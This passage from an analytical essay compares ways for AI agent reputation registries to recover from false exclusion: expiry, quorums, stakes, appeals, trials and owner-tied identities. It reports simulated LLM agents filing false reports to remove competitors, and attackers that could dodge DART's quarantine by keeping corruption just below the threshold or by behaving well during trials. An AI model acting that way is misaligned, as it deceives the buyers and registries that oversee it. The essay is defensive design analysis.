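Several operators have shut down their blocklists by listing every address on the internet, so that mail servers would stop consulting them. A server that still followed such a list automatically could reject all its mail. Lewis and Sergeant therefore name an address that no working blocklist should ever include, and say a server should ignore any list that includes it. An operator of AI agents could similarly check whether a registry has flagged a test agent that should never be flagged.

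Lewis and Sergeant describe what experienced operators recommend. They did not measure how well blocklists work.

### Letting old reports expire

An internet address can change hands, and its owner can clean an infected computer. Lewis and Sergeant therefore recommend that blocklist entries expire unless the reason for them persists. In their experience, some automated lists become less accurate as time passes since the last detected problem.

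A trust score can use a half-life, the time in which a report loses half its weight. Suppose the half-life is 30 days and the only report about a newcomer is negative and false, which gives the newcomer a score of 1/3 under the beta rule. After 30 days, the report counts as half a report, and the score is 1/(0.5 + 2) = 0.4. After 90 days, it is 0.47. The score approaches 0.5, the score of a newcomer with no reports, so expiry alone cannot raise it to 0.9.

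Expiry can even hurt an established supplier. A supplier with 40 good reports and five false bad ones scores 0.87. If buyers with a threshold of 0.9 stop dealing with it, its score drops to 0.86 after one half-life because its good reports fade as well.

If only the bad reports faded, this supplier would be back above 0.9 in about 15 days. But a supplier with 40 good reports could then cheat one customer every 30 days indefinitely without its score falling below 41/44, or about 0.93, because its bad reports would never add up to more than two (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on).

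### Restricting an agent instead of banning it

A registry can restrict a doubtful agent to dealings where it can do less harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, a flagged agent had a 68% chance of being good, but a buyer whose possible loss is nine times its possible gain needs a 90% chance. Reducing the order to a tenth of its size shrinks the gain and the loss equally, so the buyer still needs a 90% chance but would lose only a tenth as much from a mistake.

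Holding back part of the payment until the buyer has checked the work lowers the threshold. If this cuts the possible loss to twice the gain, the threshold falls to 2/3, and the buyer can deal with a flagged agent. Good agents then keep some business and continue to produce evidence. However, they also face the extra checking and delay.

### Quorums and penalties for false reports

If one report can exclude an agent, competitors have a reason to file false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) placed LLM agents in three simulated settings: social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. In one version, half the agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the settings. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed its target.

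In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, most of the bad agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was because overfishing by others reduced the bad agents' own catch, whereas in the other settings removing any competitor helped them.

A quorum rule requires several independent reports before an agent loses access. Suppose each agent has ten customers, and each customer has a 2% chance of mistakenly reporting a good agent and a 30% chance of reporting a bad one.

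| Reports required | Good agents excluded | Bad agents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 97% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 62% |

Requiring a second report prevents most false exclusions with moderate drawbacks, but requiring a third lets many bad agents stay. One party with three Sybil identities can meet any of these quorums alone, but a bad agent with only two customers would never face three reports.

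A registry can also require accusers to put up a stake, which they lose if it judges their report false. Suppose an agent would gain $1,000 by removing a competitor, and the registry detects 20% of false reports. A false report then has an expected gain of $800 before counting the stake, so the stake must exceed $4,000 to make it unprofitable. If the registry also wrongly rejects 5% of true reports, an honest accuser can expect to lose $200 per report, and few buyers would pay that to warn others. Improving detection works better than raising the stake. If the registry detected 80% of false reports, a stake of just over $250 would be enough, and an honest accuser's expected loss would fall to about $13.

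Ye and Steinhardt instead tracked each agent's reliability and penalized repeated false reports increasingly heavily. Their best mechanism removed good agents at half the rate of the single-report rule while catching the same share of bad ones. Under such a rule, an honest reporter who makes an occasional mistake receives only a small penalty. A registry still needs a way to identify false reports.

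### Limiting how far and how fast a verdict travels

A rule can stop a verdict from spreading to an agent's partners, or limit how many steps it spreads. Such a limit may give up little benefit, since direct warnings alone brought most of it in the Ericsson simulation.

A verdict can also spread from one kind of work to another. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each kind of task, so an agent that fails at security audits can go on debugging code. The records give more weight to recent results and to stronger checks. Thirty audits reviewed by human experts could count for more than a longer record checked only by automated tools. But an agent with a bad record in one kind of work looks like a newcomer in the next, even if the cause was dishonesty rather than lack of skill. Chishti and colleagues would limit this by lowering scores after any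 breach of integrity.

Limiting how quickly an agent's score can change gives a registry time to catch a mistake. *ERC-8259*, a draft standard for a shared registry of AI agents on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. A score above 700 normally brings full access, and one below 300 means rejection. One safeguard under discussion would cap how much a score can change in a given period. With a cap of 50 points a day, an agent at 800 would lose full access after two days and all access after 11. A false report could do little damage before somebody checked it, but a real attacker would also keep full access for two more days.

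The registry also has a separate threat scale from 0 to 4, and an agent at level 3 ("exploit attempt") or above is rejected whatever its score. Even with the cap, a single false threat signal could therefore get an agent with a score of 990 rejected, unless the registry also required a quorum for threat signals.

### Notice and appeal

Like Kadi, an accused agent needs to know the case against it. It also needs to reach someone who can change the verdict. Lewis and Sergeant say that blocklist operators should answer removal requests within two days and must answer within seven. Operators must not use their own list to filter these requests, because the list would block the people who need to send them. An AI agent whose registry has revoked its credentials likewise needs a way to appeal without them.

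Registry operators must also not charge for removing a listing, a practice that Lewis and Sergeant compare to a protection racket. A registry that charged for removals would profit from false listings.

Many blocklists remove any address on request, without requiring an explanation. They can do this because they relist an address almost as soon as it resumes sending spam, and they limit how often anyone can request removal. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 198 good agents and 95 bad ones. Suppose each good agent brings its customers a gain of *g* per day, and each bad one causes them a loss of 9*g* per day until the registry catches it again. Readmitting all 293 then produces a gain of 198*g* per day, along with a loss of 855*g* per day until the bad agents are caught. Assuming the good agents aren't falsely flagged again, the gains offset the losses after about four days if the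 registry catches the bad agents within a day, and after about 130 days if it takes a month.

Removal on request therefore works for offences that show up quickly, like spam, but not for an agent that delivers good work for months and then disappears with a large payment. Such cases need a review of the evidence, which takes more work and is open to the mass-produced disputes that credit bureaus already face.

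Individual appeals are a slow way to correct listings caused by a faulty detector. Lewis and Sergeant describe a popular blocklist that switches off faulty detectors, removes every listing they produced and publishes an explanation. A registry can do the same only if it records which detector produced each listing.

### Trial dealings

An agent that nobody will deal with needs someone to take the first risk. EigenTrust sends some requests to peers with zero scores. Krishanamachari and Rajesh proved that every agent keeps a positive score under their ranking system, even an agent without a history, but a tiny score won't get it past a strict gate. In *AgentValve*, an agent that the system trusts from the start can set aside a fixed budget of trust for new providers. This limits how much the network risks on them, but Sybil identities could use up the budget before honest newcomers do.

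Trials can also separate good flagged agents from bad ones. Suppose each of the 293 flagged agents gets seven closely checked trial tasks and returns only if it does all of them honestly. If good agents are honest in 99% of dealings and bad ones in 80%, about 185 good agents and 20 bad ones pass. The share of good agents rises from 68% to 90%, which is enough to justify dealing with them for a buyer whose possible loss is nine times its possible gain.

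The result would be much worse if the bad agents could recognize the trials and behave well until the trials ended. Trials also cost the buyer that runs them, while other buyers benefit for free, so a registry may have to pay for them.

### Why honest newcomers pay for whitewashing

Every rule that helps a wrongly excluded agent return also helps a cheat return. If new identities are easy to get, a cheat doesn't need these rules, because it can whitewash its record by registering again. Buyers then have reason to distrust all newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the loss this distrust causes.

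In their model, players meet in random pairs and can look up the record of any identity. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction *α* of the players leaves, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

If players cannot change identities, other players can punish a defector in the next round, and almost everyone cooperates. A defector who can change identities freely takes a new one and escapes punishment. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after any defection, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

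The workable solution is a system of dues, in which newcomers cooperate with veterans and veterans sometimes defect against them. A veteran that cheats and starts again as a newcomer can expect the same treatment. If players stay for ten rounds on average (*α* = 0.1), this deters cheating when veterans defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Each of these defections reduces the pair's total payoff from 2 to 1.

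The average payoff per round is then

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average and 11% if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers have to suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

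As dues, new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded cards for the game Magic had to send theirs first. Friedman and Resnick note that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than letting veterans gain at newcomers' expense. A discount benefits the buyer, but when a small trial order replaces a larger one, both sides lose the value of the larger order. A trial also produces evidence about the agent, a benefit their model doesn't count.

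An entry fee can replace dues without this waste, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a similar problem for AI agents. A better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

Suppose an agent earns $100 a month, and a new identity costs $50 and takes three months to attract the same business. Cheating would cost it $350. If customers have entrusted it with $1,000, it gains $650 by taking the money and starting again. A stake of more than $650 would make cheating unprofitable, but honest agents would have to tie up the same amount. Gatta and colleagues warn that staking can make honest operation more expensive and affect how much effort agents put into their work.

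### Tying agents to their owners

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes that agents, including those that other agents help create, should be able to enter a market only under the verified legal identity of their owner. If buyers could see an owner's whole record, a cheat could not escape its history by registering a new agent, and newcomers whose owners have clean records would no longer have to accept worse treatment because of cheats who re-register.

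However, owners would lose their anonymity, and the registry would have to detect false documents and shell companies. One bad agent could also damage all of its owner's other agents, which is another form of exclusion by association.

Friedman and Resnick describe a more private method. An intermediary gives each person only one identifier for each market and uses cryptography so that it never learns which identifier belongs to whom. Since a cheat cannot get a second identifier in the same market, buyers can treat newcomers well again. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since one owner can run thousands of agents.

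Permanent identities also make it harder for wrongly excluded agents to return. An honest agent with a false record can now start again under a new name, on the terms given to newcomers. If the record follows its owner permanently, the agent can regain business only through expiry of the record, a trial or a successful appeal. A registry that ties agents to owners therefore has a greater need for rules that provide these options.

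### Where current proposals differ

Four recent proposals for AI agents differ most in what happens after an agent is judged to be bad.

| Proposal | Reason for action | Response | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | breach of trust | rapid blocking, possible loss of stake | resumption if a review finds the interruption unwarranted |
| *ERC-8259* | score below 300 or threat level of 3 or more | rejection | no appeal procedure or expiry date |
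| Chishti and colleagues | weak record or breach of integrity | less access, more collateral, stricter checks | good results on lower-stake tasks |
| Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART* | average anomaly score of 0.65 or more over the last five tasks | permanent quarantine | none |

Tomašev and colleagues propose graded market-wide emergency measures in addition to rapid blocking. These range from higher transaction costs or rate limits for some agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. They also propose that agents post a deposit, which an agent would lose only after an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. They have not tested these recommendations.

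ERC-8259 has a middle band of restricted access for scores between 300 and 700, but its rules don't cover an agent with a score above 700 and a threat level of 2. Its author also left open who may change scores and whether an agent should keep its reputation when its underlying model changes. If every upgrade cleared the record, a cheating agent could erase its history by upgrading, and honest agents would have to earn trust again after each improvement. But a record carried over in full might describe a model that no longer exists. The author suggests carrying over part of it.

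In the discussion of the draft, the operator of a service that has scored about 20,000 agent wallets objected that a score of 400 could be based on one observation or 200. They recommended publishing a confidence level with each score, so that a gate could give an agent with little history restricted access instead of rejecting it as if it had a bad record.

Chishti and colleagues describe the clearest way for excluded agents to return, but their framework is conceptual and they report no experiments. They leave open how best to treat agents with no history, mentioning higher stakes, isolated test environments and demonstration tasks as possibilities.

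DART is the only one of the four with experimental results. Kumal and colleagues simulated 19 honest agents and three attackers that began to corrupt 60%, 70% or 100% of their work in round 30. DART quarantined all three attackers within 20 rounds and did not quarantine any honest agents. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.65 led to a false quarantine rate of 13.2%. At thresholds of 0.55 and above, there were no false quarantines, but DART took longer to catch attackers.

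Kumal and colleagues did not test attackers that know the threshold. An agent that corrupted three of every five tasks could keep its average near 0.6 and avoid quarantine, although its reputation would fall and it would get less work. The formula can also permanently quarantine a newcomer after one task. The average covers only the tasks an agent has done so far, so a newcomer that completely fails its first task scores at least 0.8, which is enough for quarantine. Later good work can raise an agent's reputation score in DART, but a quarantined agent gets no work, so its score cannot recover.

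### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of old reports | outdated or false records that nobody corrects | cheats recover too; good reports also fade | email operators' experience |
| Graded restriction | good agents that lose all business and produce no new evidence | extra checking; some harm continues | untested designs for AI agents |
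| Quorum of independent reporters | exclusion because of one mistaken or malicious report | misses more bad agents; Sybil identities can fill it | calculation |
| Penalties for false reports | accusations against competitors | can deter honest reporters; the registry must check reports | simulations with LLM agents |
| Limits on distance and speed | exclusion cascades | attackers and their accomplices keep access longer | simulation of phone networks, for distance |
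| Notice and appeal | false records that the accused agent cannot see or contest | staff time; mass-produced disputes | practice in email and credit reporting |
| Trial dealings | newcomers and excluded agents that cannot earn a better score | cheats may behave well until the trial ends | EigenTrust simulations |
| Identities tied to owners | whitewashing, and the dues it imposes on honest newcomers | less privacy; false records are harder to escape | game theory |
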